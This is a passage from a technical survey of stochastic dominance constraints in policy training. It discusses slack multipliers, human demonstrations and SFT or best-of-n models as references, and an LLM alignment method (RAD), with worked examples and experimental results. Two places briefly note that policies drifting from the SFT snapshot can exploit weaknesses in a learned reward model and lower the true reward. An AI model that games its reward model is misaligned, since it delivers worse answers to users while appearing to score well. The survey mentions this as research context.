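A constraint can be slack at the chosen policy and still have determined the choice. Suppose the developers can choose only between the learner, with outcomes 4, 6 and 8, and a policy with outcomes 0, 6 and 13. The second policy has the higher average, 6.33, but it fails the constraint because its worst outcome, 0, is below the SFT model's, 1. The developers therefore keep the learner, which beats the SFT model at every quantile, but without the constraint they would have chosen the second policy. This cannot happen in a convex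 problem, but neural network training is not convex, so a multiplier of zero shows only that the constraint does not prevent small changes to the current policy.

### Permitted regression

The permitted regression at a quantile $q$ is the gap between the current policy and the reference:

$$R(q)=Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q).$$

The gap at a quantile measures how far the policy's outcome could fall there and still satisfy a first-order constraint. The gaps for the learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8 are as follows.

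| Reference | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Human demonstrator | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Previous version | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller | −1 | 1 | 3 |

A negative number means the learner already falls short there. Under a second-order constraint, the relevant gaps are between running totals. The objective determines whether training uses up the permitted regression. In the example it does, because the trade raises the average. If the objective also rose with the worst outcome, training might never use the same slack.

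To compare how soon slack appears, suppose the learner starts as a copy of the SFT model and improves by the same amount at all three outcomes. The next table shows how much it must improve before it has slack everywhere.

| Reference | First order | Second order | First order with a margin of 1 | Second order with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Human demonstrator | 2 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.33 |
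| Previous version | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safe controller | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Training starts from the SFT model, so the first improvement creates slack against it. Likewise, a successor that starts from the previous version's parameters gains slack against that version with its first improvement. The successor also starts with slack against the SFT model and second-order slack against the demonstrator, but it must improve by more than 2 points to gain slack against the controller. Starting from a copy of the reference makes the constraint feasible, but the constraint then goes slack almost at once if training goes well.

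If the policy improves evenly across quantiles, adding a margin to the constraint keeps it binding until the policy has improved further by the size of the margin. A learner that keeps improving will eventually exceed any fixed margin, but the margin still limits how far the policy can fall afterwards. With a margin of 1 point at every quantile, the SFT reference would require a worst outcome of at least 2, which would exclude the policy with outcomes 1, 6 and 12.

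A margin on the total gain may not help. The learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8 beats the SFT model by an average of 2 points across the quantiles. The policy with outcomes 1, 6 and 12 beats it by 2.33, because its large gain at the top outweighs having no gain at the bottom. A margin of 2 would therefore admit both. Chittepu and colleagues set such a margin, at 10 points of cost, and their method has this weakness unless the designer gives the worst quantiles more weight, which the method allows.

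### A good policy or a poor reference

A gap of 3 points could mean that the policy is excellent or that the reference is bad, and the gap alone does not show which. Comparing both with a stronger standard $S$ splits the gap into two parts:

$$Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)=\big[Q_\pi(q)-Q_S(q)\big]+\big[Q_S(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big].$$

If the SFT model is the reference and the previous version is the standard, the learner's gaps of 3, 2 and 1 each have two parts. The learner beats the previous version by 1, 0 and 0, and the previous version beats the SFT model by 2, 2 and 1, so most of the slack comes from the weakness of the SFT model. The policy with outcomes 1, 6 and 12 has gaps of 0, 2 and 5 to the SFT model, but its gaps to the previous version are −2, 0 and 4. Its lowest outcome is 2 below the previous version's, which the comparison with the SFT model does not show.

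If there is no stronger policy to compare with, developers can ask whether they would deploy a policy exactly as good as the reference, because a slack constraint permits anything down to that level. Suppose a learner earns 7, 8 or 9 and the controller is the reference. The learner's lowest return could fall from 7 to 5, which the developers would accept if they trust the controller to run the system. If the reference is instead an SFT model that they would refuse to release, a policy's dominance over that model is not enough reason to accept it.

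### Detecting the change

Where training adjusts a multiplier, its value over time is the cheapest sign. Chittepu and colleagues use a single multiplier $\lambda$ and update it by dual ascent, which in its basic form is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\ \lambda_k-\alpha s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the slack at step $k$, which is negative if the policy violates the constraint, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The multiplier rises during violations and falls while there is slack. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which trains a motion planner for self-driving cars, a multiplier of zero means the constraint is inactive, a finite positive value means it is active, and an infinite value means it is infeasible. In practice the planner treats any value above a set threshold as infinite.

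The same key equates zero with "safe", which is reasonable when the constraint itself expresses a safety limit, but not when it expresses dominance. The multiplier for the SFT reference is zero for the policy with outcomes 1, 6 and 12, whether or not an outcome of 1 is acceptable. With a required total like the one Chittepu and colleagues use, the multiplier can reach zero while the learner is worse than the reference at some quantiles, because the total leaves those quantiles out.

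The multiplier can also take time to fall after slack appears. If it is at one third when a slack of one third appears, and the step size is 0.01, it takes 100 updates to reach zero. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves, for its own training method, that a multiplier above a certain bound cannot rise while the policy satisfies the constraint. Until the policy satisfies it, the multiplier can rise further above the bound, but only by an amount that shrinks towards zero as training continues.

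Multipliers behave less regularly when a neural network supplies a separate one for each state of the system. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary dual ascent then makes training oscillate severely. They stabilise it by training the network towards a target value at each update. A single near-zero reading from an oscillating multiplier is weak evidence that the constraint has stopped binding, so developers should look at a long stretch of training.

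Some methods have no adjustable multiplier to plot. Dai and colleagues fix the total weight in advance and track the share of thresholds at which the solution violates the constraint. This share measures violations but not slack. For example, when the reference is the SFT model, the share is zero for the learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8, and it is still zero after the learner's worst outcome has fallen to 1.

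Measuring slack at each quantile shows changes that a pass result does not. At each checkpoint, developers can record how much the policy could regress and still pass, and compare the policy with the best earlier checkpoint. In the example, over training, the gap to the SFT model would shrink from 3 to 0 at the worst outcome and grow from 1 to 5 at the best outcome.

A single summary number is less informative. Cen and colleagues propose using the least favourable difference in expected shortfall over a range of thresholds, which depends partly on where the designer starts the range. For the learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8, the smallest advantage over the SFT model is one third of a point if the range starts at 2, and two thirds if it starts at 3.

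The full record is easy to compute. For two finite lists of outcomes, the difference in expected shortfall is piecewise linear in the threshold, so its largest and smallest values occur at recorded outcomes. Lakshmanan and colleagues prove that checking finitely many thresholds, or finitely many risk levels, is also enough to verify dominance at higher orders. The lowest quantiles remain the least certain, because a few hundred test runs will probably miss a fall that affects one run in 10,000.

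Training again without the constraint is the most direct test of whether it binds. Everything else should stay the same, and developers need several runs of each kind because neural network training results vary. If the two sets of outcome distributions agree within sampling error, the constraint made no detectable difference. If they differ, the constraint affected the result at some stage, even if its multiplier ended at zero. Dai and colleagues made this type of comparison using a method called Greedy, which ignores the dominance constraints, to find out how low the cost could go without them.

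Such a rerun doubles the compute needed for training. Restarting from a late checkpoint without the constraint takes less compute, but it tests only whether the constraint still matters from that point on. Replacing the SFT model with a stronger reference can be more useful than removing the constraint. In the example, removing the SFT constraint changes nothing, while using the previous version as the reference lowers the average from 6.33 to 6.11 and raises the worst outcome from 1 to 3. Developers can then decide whether the better worst outcome is worth losing 0.22 points on average.

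### Whether a slack constraint is harmless

Slack can seem harmless because the policy already does better than the constraint requires. If further training pushes the policy back down to the reference, the constraint will bind again before the policy violates it. If training has ended, the policy will not change. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should be glad to have the policy with outcomes 1, 6 and 12.

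The developers already had a policy that never earned less than 4, and a constraint meant to protect the worst outcomes let training lower that minimum by 3 points, even though the guarantee relative to the reference still holds. Neither that policy nor its replacement dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much the worst outcome matters. When the constraint is slack, training selects the policy that scores higher on the objective, without anyone having made that judgement. After a pass, developers may also credit the constraint for a good lower tail that it did not help produce, and then rely on it in the next round of training.

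The objection holds when the reference performs well enough for the task, since falling to its level does no serious harm. It also holds when the objective doesn't reward the learner for making its worst outcomes worse in exchange for gains elsewhere. It is weakest when developers chose the reference because it was available, as they often do with the SFT model.

Cen and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the reference during training. Their method accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one by a set amount at every threshold in the range. The permitted regression is therefore zero at the start of each round, so a learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8 could not move to 1, 6 and 12.

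The experiment simulated a walk along a cliff, where reaching the goal earned 1 point, falling lost 1 point, and the walker sometimes moved in a random direction. The new method averaged 0.484, similar to the 0.479 from ordinary training on the average return, but it led to fewer falls and less expected shortfall throughout. The experiment had no run with a fixed dominance reference, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from moving the reference.

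A moving reference also has a drawback. If the current reference earned 4, 6 or 8, the constraint would reject a policy that earned 3.9, 6 or 30, although most people would gladly give up a tenth of a point for a chance at 30.

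## Experiments that take human demonstrations as the reference

Recorded human demonstrations stay fixed while the learner improves. The policy that earns 3.9, 6 or 30 points would be rejected under a moving reference, but it first-order dominates the human demonstrator, who earns 2, 5 or 9.

Engineers can use a record of demonstrations to require that the learner match the demonstrators' average, match or beat their outcome distribution, or beat every demonstration. A demonstrator with outcomes 2, 5 and 9 averages 5.33, and a policy that always earns 6 exceeds that. This policy also dominates the demonstrator in the second order, as does any policy whose outcome is constant and at least equal to the reference's average. It does not dominate in the first order because the demonstrator sometimes earns 9. To beat every demonstration, it would have to earn at least 9 in every run, whereas first-order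 dominance would allow it to earn 2, 5 or 9 like the demonstrator.

### Matching the average or the distribution

Many imitation methods target the demonstrators' average. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs the demonstrators seem to have been avoiding, then looks for behaviour that keeps those costs low. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that the probability of a behaviour falls exponentially as its cost rises, and picks the costs that make the recorded behaviour most likely. The fitted model matches the demonstrators' average on every feature it measures, such as the time taken, but the spread around that average can still be quite different.

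In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead look for the policy whose return distribution is closest to the expert's. Like Dentcheva and Yi, they measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average change in return needed to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is $\varepsilon$, the two policies' average returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and their averages over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs differ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. A learner 1 point away from the expert could therefore average up to 20 points less than the expert over the worst 5% of runs.

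They also prove that a policy that looks only at the current situation cannot always match a human expert. People who are behind schedule may take risks they would avoid when ahead. In a three-step problem with returns between 0 and 3, every policy that ignores the past is at least 0.5 away from the expert. A policy that also keeps a running total of its reward can match the expert exactly.

The Wasserstein distance ignores direction, so a learner that beats the expert at every quantile scores as badly as one that falls short by the same amounts. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses first-order dominance, which has a direction, but there the expert has to dominate the learner. The violation is

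$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_{E}(z)-F_{\pi}(z)\big]_+\,dz,$$

where $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the expert's and the learner's returns. The integrand is positive wherever the expert is more likely than the learner to end up at or below $z$. Training adjusts the inferred reward to reduce this violation, on the assumption that the expert did at least as well as the learner by the expert's own standards. It also adjusts the policy to earn more under that reward, usually by raising the average of its worst 5% of returns. At the optimum the two distributions should coincide, so the method aims to reproduce the expert's results and attitude to risk, and does not aim to surpass them.

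The experts in the main tests were trained agents controlling simulated robots, which lost points at random if they moved too fast or tilted too far. A running robot had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. From ten demonstrations, the method reached an average return of 3,469 for the runner, against the expert's 3,540. It reached 886 against 892 for a hopping robot and 1,526 against 1,478 for a walking one. Behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, averaged 2,828, 346 and 1,321 for the same three robots. These figures are averages, but a plot of 200 runs also showed that the runner's return distribution was close to the expert's. In a related test, replacing the dominance term with a comparison of averages cut the score from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scored 0 and the best 1.

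Under ordinary rewards without random penalties, the runner averaged 7,779 against the expert's 12,175. More data raised the runner's average to 11,239, but both of its averages are too low for first- or second-order dominance over the expert.

Dominance under an inferred reward is informative only if the inference is right. For the simulated runner, the inferred average returns had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. In recordings of freely moving mice, the inferred rewards had a correlation of only about 0.3 with brain dopamine, which earlier work had treated as a reward signal.

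### Beating every demonstration

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, argue that a learner should try to outperform all the demonstrations. They describe each piece of behaviour by its totals on several cost features $f_1,\dots,f_K$. For a car journey, these might be the minutes taken and the number of times the driver braked hard. The learned behaviour $\xi$ Pareto dominates a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ if it costs no more on any feature:

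$$f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\quad\text{for every } k.$$

The learned behaviour is then no worse than the demonstration under whatever weights the demonstrator gave to the features. The weights can differ between demonstrations, for example if one driver was late for work and another had a sleeping child in the back.

The superhuman percentile is the share of demonstrations that the learned behaviour Pareto dominates. Behaviour is $\gamma$-superhuman if

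$$\Pr\big(f_k(\xi)\le f_k(\tilde\xi)\ \text{for every } k\big)\ge\gamma$$

for a demonstration drawn at random from the population. Ziebart and colleagues would like $\gamma$ to be 1, but often no behaviour achieves that. They therefore minimise the subdominance, which measures how far the behaviour is from beating a demonstration by a set margin. For feature $k$ it is

$$\text{subdom}_k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\big[\alpha_k\big(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)+\beta_k\big]_+ .$$

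The slope $\alpha_k$ sets how much each unit of cost matters, and $\beta_k$ sets the margin. Ziebart and colleagues use $\beta_k=1$ throughout, so the subdominance reaches zero once the behaviour's cost is $1/\alpha_k$ lower than the demonstration's. They either sum the subdominance over all features or take the largest value, then average over the demonstrations.

Suppose there is one feature with a slope of 0.5, so the learner's cost must be at least 2 units below a demonstration's for the subdominance to be zero. If the learner's cost is 6 and three demonstrations have costs of 5, 7 and 20, the subdominances are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The learner already beats the worst demonstration by far more than the margin, so raising that demonstration's cost from 20 to 40 would not change any of the subdominances. It would, however, loosen the target of a method that used the average demonstration cost,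 from 10.7 to 17.3.

Good demonstrations have the opposite effect. If the best one had a cost of 1 instead of 5, its subdominance would be 3.5, and training would push harder to reduce the learner's cost. This would be true whether the demonstrator drove well or met only green lights.

Demonstrations that the learner has not yet beaten by more than the margin are called support vectors, after a similar idea in classification. Training first finds the behaviour that scores best under the current feature weights, then identifies the support vectors. It raises a feature's slope when the behaviour beats a support vector on that feature and lowers it when the behaviour loses. It also increases the weight on features that still have support vectors, then repeats these steps.

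The number of support vectors gives a guarantee for new demonstrations. If $N$ independent demonstrations produce $S$ support vectors, the behaviour is on average at least $(1-S/N)$-superhuman on the population the demonstrations came from. With 200 demonstrations and 40 support vectors, the behaviour would beat at least 80% of new demonstrations on average.

### Pointing a cursor

To test the method on human data, Ziebart and colleagues recorded 20 people without motor impairments, each of whom moved a cursor to a circular target in 300 tasks. The six cost features were the cursor's squared distance, velocity and acceleration, summed over time, both along the line to the target and across it. The researchers then removed idle time and single-frame jitters from the recordings. The cleaned recordings beat the raw ones on every feature, so recording noise had made the reference look easier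 to beat than it was.

After training on 200 tasks, the method produced behaviour that Pareto dominated 78% of the human demonstrations in the other 100 tasks. The figure for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning was 50%. That figure rose as Ziebart and colleagues removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data, but it never exceeded 72%.

A perfect copy of the participants would score at most 50%, if no two demonstrations tie. Two demonstrations drawn at random are equally likely to beat each other, so each wins at most half the time. The copy would score less than 50% if many pairs involved a trade-off between features, because neither demonstration in such a pair beats the other.

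The 78% figure also doesn't show whether the other 22% of demonstrations were better, because a demonstration is not Pareto-dominated if it does better on a single feature, even if it does much worse on the other five.

The percentile also isn't a test of first-order dominance over the participants. The learned behaviour follows one path for each task, so it has a single cost for a given set of feature weights. It has first-order dominance over the 20 people only if that cost is no higher than the lowest of theirs. Second-order dominance only requires the cost to be no higher than their average.

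Cleaning the training data by removing slow demonstrations gradually lowered the subdominance method's score, because some of those demonstrations were support vectors that resembled the test data. Maximum-entropy learning did better once at least 70% of the training demonstrations were gone. When Ziebart and colleagues cleaned the test data in the same way, the subdominance method stayed ahead at every level of cleaning.

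They also checked how much the method depends on a small set of demonstrations. The average cost of behaviour learned from a single task was 1.03% higher than that of behaviour learned from all 200, compared with 3.68% higher for the maximum-entropy method, so a few lucky movements did not greatly distort the result in this experiment.

### When no policy beats them all

The reference becomes harder to beat whenever a demonstration achieves the lowest cost so far on some feature. In *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023), the behaviour to improve on is a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The cost features are the error rate and several measures of unequal treatment between groups.

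Suppose three decision makers have error rates of 10%, 15% and 25%, and between-group gaps of 8, 5 and 2 percentage points. To beat all three, a classifier needs an error rate of at most 10% and a gap of at most 2 points, a combination none of the three achieved. To beat two of them, it could have an error rate of 10% with a gap of 5 points, or 15% with a gap of 2.

Adding a demonstration can shrink the set of policies that beat every demonstration, but cannot enlarge it. If a fourth decision maker refused every applicant, their gap in acceptance rates would be zero, and a classifier would need a gap of exactly zero to beat all four. If no available classifier has a zero gap and an error rate of 10% or less, the set is empty. Memarrast and colleagues say that beating every demonstration by a margin is often infeasible.

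Adding a demonstration to a larger set still raises the standard for the learned policy quite often. Among 21 independent demonstrations, the last has a 1 in 21 chance of being the best on any given feature. If six features vary independently, it has about a 25% chance of being the best on at least one.

Memarrast and colleagues also point out that, if ties don't count, at most 22% of people can be 78%-superhuman, and the share may be far smaller if many pairs involve trade-offs. Beating everyone is therefore a much stricter standard than human performance.

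Their experiments used two standard datasets, Adult (census records) and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants). An artificial decision maker with adjustable random error stood in for people. The classifier's superhuman percentile rose rapidly as that error increased, so a high percentile, like a large gap in returns, may reflect only a weak reference.

### Demonstrations as evidence of what people accept

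*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos et al., 2025) reinterprets the same comparison using Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people facing a hard decision settle for something acceptable instead of searching for the best option. A beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content because it did not crash. On this view, each demonstration is evidence of what its demonstrator finds acceptable.

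If a learned policy scores no higher than the demonstration on any feature, the demonstrator should accept it too, provided the demonstrator judges by some combination of those features and never counts a higher score as better. The demonstrator might also have accepted something worse than the demonstration, so failing to match a lucky demonstration is weaker evidence against a policy than it would be if demonstrations represented the demonstrators' minimum standard.

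Focused satisficing uses reinforcement learning to reduce subdominance directly, instead of searching for an optimal path. A variant compares short stretches of behaviour, so the learner can copy a good stretch from a demonstration that was poor overall.

In five simulated environments, Shah and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from deliberately imperfect trained policies. They measured how often a learned policy Pareto dominated a demonstration and divided that by how often one demonstration dominated another. A ratio of 1 means the policy did as well as a randomly chosen demonstration. The table also gives average returns, which were not available to the learners. Adversarial imitation, one of the alternatives, trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's.

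| Environment | Method | Dominance ratio | Average return | Demonstrations' average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Focused satisficing | 2.64 | 198 | 116 |
| Lunar lander | Focused satisficing | 1.03 | 268 | 113 |
| Lunar lander | Focused satisficing, learned features | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Hopper | Focused satisficing | 1.63 | 1,470 | 858 |
| Hopper | Adversarial imitation | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
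| Runner | Focused satisficing | 1.93 | 1,591 | 686 |
| Walker | Focused satisficing | 1.44 | 1,688 | 891 |
| Walker | Behavioural cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |

The main version of the method had a ratio above 1 in all five environments and a higher average return than the demonstrations. Alternatives had much higher ratios in some environments but close to zero in others. Adversarial imitation, for example, had a ratio of 6.40 on the hopper and 0 on the lander.

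Three rows have a high ratio but a return below the demonstrations' average. In the most striking case, the lander policy that learned its own features dominated demonstrations more than twice as often as another demonstration did, yet its average return of −269 was below the worst of the 100 demonstrations, −196. The features that determined the ratio measured position, speed and tilt, so a policy could do well on all of them and still do badly on whatever else the return rewards.

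Adding features helps with this problem but makes the test harder to pass. The policy can do worse than a demonstration on each new feature, so the superhuman percentile can only fall or stay the same. Designers who leave out a feature for this reason may be hiding the harm they most need to measure.

Even with the right features, behaviour that the demonstrator accepts may not be acceptable to others. A learner driver may be happy with a journey that frightened the passengers, and people may tolerate mistakes from a beginner that they would not tolerate from a machine sold to thousands of customers.

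### Demonstrators who want different things

Demonstrators sometimes disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose half of them take the motorway and half take the coast road. One passenger values the motorway at 1 and the coast road at 0, and another values them the other way round. A compromise route worth 0.6 to each passenger beats the demonstrations' average of 0.5 for both. But it fails first-order dominance for both, because it never gives either passenger a value of 1, which the demonstrations do half the time. A policy that takes each road half the time satisfies first-order dominance for both passengers because it matches the demonstrations.

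*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) requires the learner to dominate the demonstrations' reward distribution across a range of reward functions, so that one kind of demonstration cannot crowd out the others. The method pairs the learner's behaviour with demonstrations using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total penalty across pairs is as small as possible. Training then compares the behaviour and the demonstration in each pair.

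*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea when people can rank results but not score them. The method moves probability from one result to another only if every ranker places the new result at least as high. Such a move never lowers a ranker's expected reward under any scores consistent with that person's ranking.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that travels from a start point to a goal. Two rankers preferred short paths, but only one also preferred paths that avoided certain grey areas. The reference was a policy cloned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences. They took 100 samples from each trained policy and 100 from the reference, then counted how many they could pair one-to-one so that the ranker preferred the trained policy's sample in each pair. If all 100 can be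 paired this way, the trained policy's samples first-order stochastically dominate the reference's according to that ranker.

| Method | Matched pairs, ranker 1 | Matched pairs, ranker 2 | Random pairs won, ranker 1 | Random pairs won, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix of true rewards | 79.0% | 36.4% | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Self-play on preferences | 100% | 41.0% | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| Stochastic dominance | 100% | 98.8% | 69.2% | 72.1% |

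The dominance method nearly passed for both rankers, while the alternatives gave up performance on ranker 2. Unlike most experiments in this area, this one compares whole distributions. It also shows that a win rate can be misleading, since the dominance method won only about 70% of random pairs even though nearly all the samples could be matched in its favour.

Protecting both rankers reduced the overall improvement. On an equal mix of their rewards, self-play improved on the reference by 1.77 standard deviations and the dominance method by 1.09. A designer who cares only about total benefit would choose self-play, even though it leaves ranker 2 worse off than the reference does.

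### Which people, and what a machine can do

The guarantee based on support vectors covers only the population that the demonstrations came from. Ziebart and colleagues' participants had no motor impairments, so beating 78% of their movements is weak evidence about how a policy compares with people who have such impairments. The recordings also come from only 20 people. Someone who is quick in one task is probably quick in the next, so the effective sample for a claim about people in general is much closer to 20 than to 6,000. Regulators of automated vehicles can avoid sampling by defining a model driver, but a learner that trains on recordings needs real people to record.

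Shah and colleagues also recorded non-expert players steering the lunar lander with a game controller. Their landings averaged 173 points and ranged from −419 to 303. Of ten policies trained on these recordings, only the main version of focused satisficing exceeded the players' average, with an average of 193. Behavioural cloning averaged −75. A learned policy can therefore exceed the average of ordinary players in this game, but a designer who used the players as the reference and tried only one of the other methods might wrongly conclude that the constraint was infeasible.

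The successful policy's scores had a standard deviation of only 5. If every landing scored at least 173, the policy would dominate the players in the second order. First-order dominance would also require it to reach 303 sometimes, so the players' best landings would still be hard to match. Experts' scores would presumably be harder to match across the whole distribution.

Human performance is a weak reference in some respects. Shah and colleagues list faster reactions, more precise control and perfect memory among the advantages of machines. In the cursor experiment, the learner easily beat every demonstration on the three features that measured sideways movement, because people's hands wander off the straight line to the target and a computed path need not. Those features soon stopped influencing training, but the demonstrations still mattered for movement along the line, where reaching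 the target sooner requires moving faster.

In other tasks, even the best human demonstrations are a weak reference. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for about two decades, so a program could lose much of its strength and still dominate a grandmaster's results.

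## Experiments that take the fine-tuned starting model as the reference

Developers can sample from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as often as they like, whereas human demonstrations are finite. Most developers already have an SFT model loaded during training. In the usual arrangement, described in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they freeze a snapshot of the model after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, then measure how far the learned model has moved from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they penalise this distance because a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the learned reward model instead of giving better answers. The same snapshot can serve as the reference for a dominance constraint.

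With 10,000 sampled answers, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts the recorded distribution within 1.4 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence, compared with 30 points for 20 recordings of people. Developers can also put the same questions to both models, so that neither gets an easier set. However, they still need a large set of questions, because even 10,000 answers to 100 questions, though precise for those 100, are a poor guide to everything else users might ask.

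### Beating the SFT model without training

Suppose developers draw two answers to a question from the SFT model, score both and keep the better one. The resulting policy first-order dominates the SFT model on that score without further training.

Let $F(z)$ be the probability that a single answer scores $z$ or less. The best of $n$ independent answers scores $z$ or less only if all $n$ of them do, so its distribution function is

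$$F_n(z)=F(z)^n\le F(z),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad Q_n(q)=Q(q^{1/n})\ge Q(q).$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states this dominance as a proposition. For $n=2$, the median score of the chosen answers is at the SFT model's 71st percentile, since $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. The table gives the same calculation for larger $n$, the average gain if scores follow a normal distribution, and Mroueh's upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the SFT model, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a model's answer probabilities have moved.

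| Answers drawn | New 5th percentile was the old | New median was the old | Average gain, in standard deviations | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22nd | 71st | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 47th | 84th | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 83rd | 96th | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 95th | 99th | 2.34 | 3.17 |

The percentiles apply to one question at a time. Over a mixture of questions, best-of-$n$ still dominates the SFT model, but usually by less, because some questions are harder than others. For example, if every answer to half the questions is bad and every answer to the other half is good, drawing more answers does not improve the results.

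Ordinary reinforcement learning also clears this bar if it finds the best policy for its objective. When training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. Of any two answers to a question, the one with the higher reward gains probability relative to the other, which is enough for first-order dominance. The result is also similar to best-of-$n$. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows, for a simplified language model in which each symbol depends on the one before, that the two distributions become close as answers get longer.

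A dominance constraint on the reward that training already maximises is therefore nearly redundant when the SFT model is the reference. The constraint has more effect when it applies to a different quantity, such as harm, while training maximises helpfulness.

### Best-of-n as a stronger reference

Developers can make the reference harder to dominate by raising $n$. Best-of-two dominates the SFT model, best-of-three dominates best-of-two, and so on. Each of these references is attainable, since developers can deploy best-of-$n$ itself if they have the compute to generate and score $n$ answers to every question.

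In the running example, the SFT model earns 1, 4 or 7 with equal probability. Its best-of-two earns 1 with probability 1/9, 4 with probability 1/3 and 7 with probability 5/9, for an average of 5.33. The learner with outcomes 4, 6 and 8 dominates this reference in the second order but not in the first, because best-of-two earns at least 7 in more than half of runs and the learner in only a third. Best-of-three averages 6, the same as the learner, and the learner no longer dominates it in either order.

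Using best-of-two as the reference would also have prevented the regression that the SFT reference allowed, in which training moved the learner from 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 6 and 12. The new policy earns 1 in a third of runs, while best-of-two does so in only a ninth, so the new policy fails both first-order and second-order dominance. Under a second-order constraint, training would have stopped at 3, 6 and 9.33, the same point as with the previous version, which earns 3, 6 or 8, as the reference. In this example, a developer with no previous version could have kept the worst outcome from falling below 3 by drawing two answers for the reference instead of one.

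The worst possible outcome of best-of-$n$ is 1 for every $n$, because all $n$ answers earn 1 with probability $3^{-n}$. Best-of-$n$ can earn at most 7. If a learner sometimes produces a better answer than any the SFT model could give, that does not help it in the comparison at the lower quantiles.

A larger $n$ also makes the reference depend more on the scoring model. Mroueh proves that the true improvement is smaller when the learned reward overestimates the "golden" reward it approximates. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that the golden reward falls once a policy moves far enough from its starting point, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$. Best-of-64 is therefore a stronger reference than best-of-four by the model's scores, but people might not judge its answers to be better.

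### How Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance works

Chittepu and colleagues call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers. They then used BeaverTails, a collection of human comparisons between answers, to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

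Let $Q_\pi$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ be the quantile functions of the learner's and the SFT model's costs. Lower costs are better, so two quantities describe how they compare:

$$A=\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big]_+dq,\qquad B=\int_0^1\big[Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big]_+dq.$$

$A$ adds up the gaps at quantiles where the learned policy has a lower cost than the reference, and $B$ adds up the reverse gaps, where it has a higher cost. RAD maximises the helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty, subject to $A\ge10$, and estimates $A$ from sampled answers.

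Training also requires knowing how a small change in the learner would change $A$. Chittepu and colleagues use optimal transport to work this out. They assign a penalty of $(y-x)_+$ to each unit of probability moved from a learner's cost $x$ to a reference cost $y$. The plan with the smallest total penalty pairs the costs by rank, and that total is exactly $A$.

When costs are paired by rank, the pairs change abruptly if two costs swap places. RAD therefore adds an entropy term, which spreads each cost over several partners so that the result changes smoothly. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard algorithm, solves the smoothed problem quickly.

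The solution assigns a bonus to each quantile of the learner's costs. Each answer receives the sum of the bonuses for all quantiles at or above its own cost, so low-cost answers receive the most. Training multiplies this sum by $\lambda$, the constraint's multiplier, adds it to the helpfulness reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Dual ascent adjusts $\lambda$. At the start, the learner is a copy of the SFT model, so $A$ is zero and $\lambda$ begins to rise.

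In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues had already trained language models with a dominance objective of this form. They used pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. In one version, they calculated the log ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's under each model, and trained the learner so that its log ratios dominated the reference model's.

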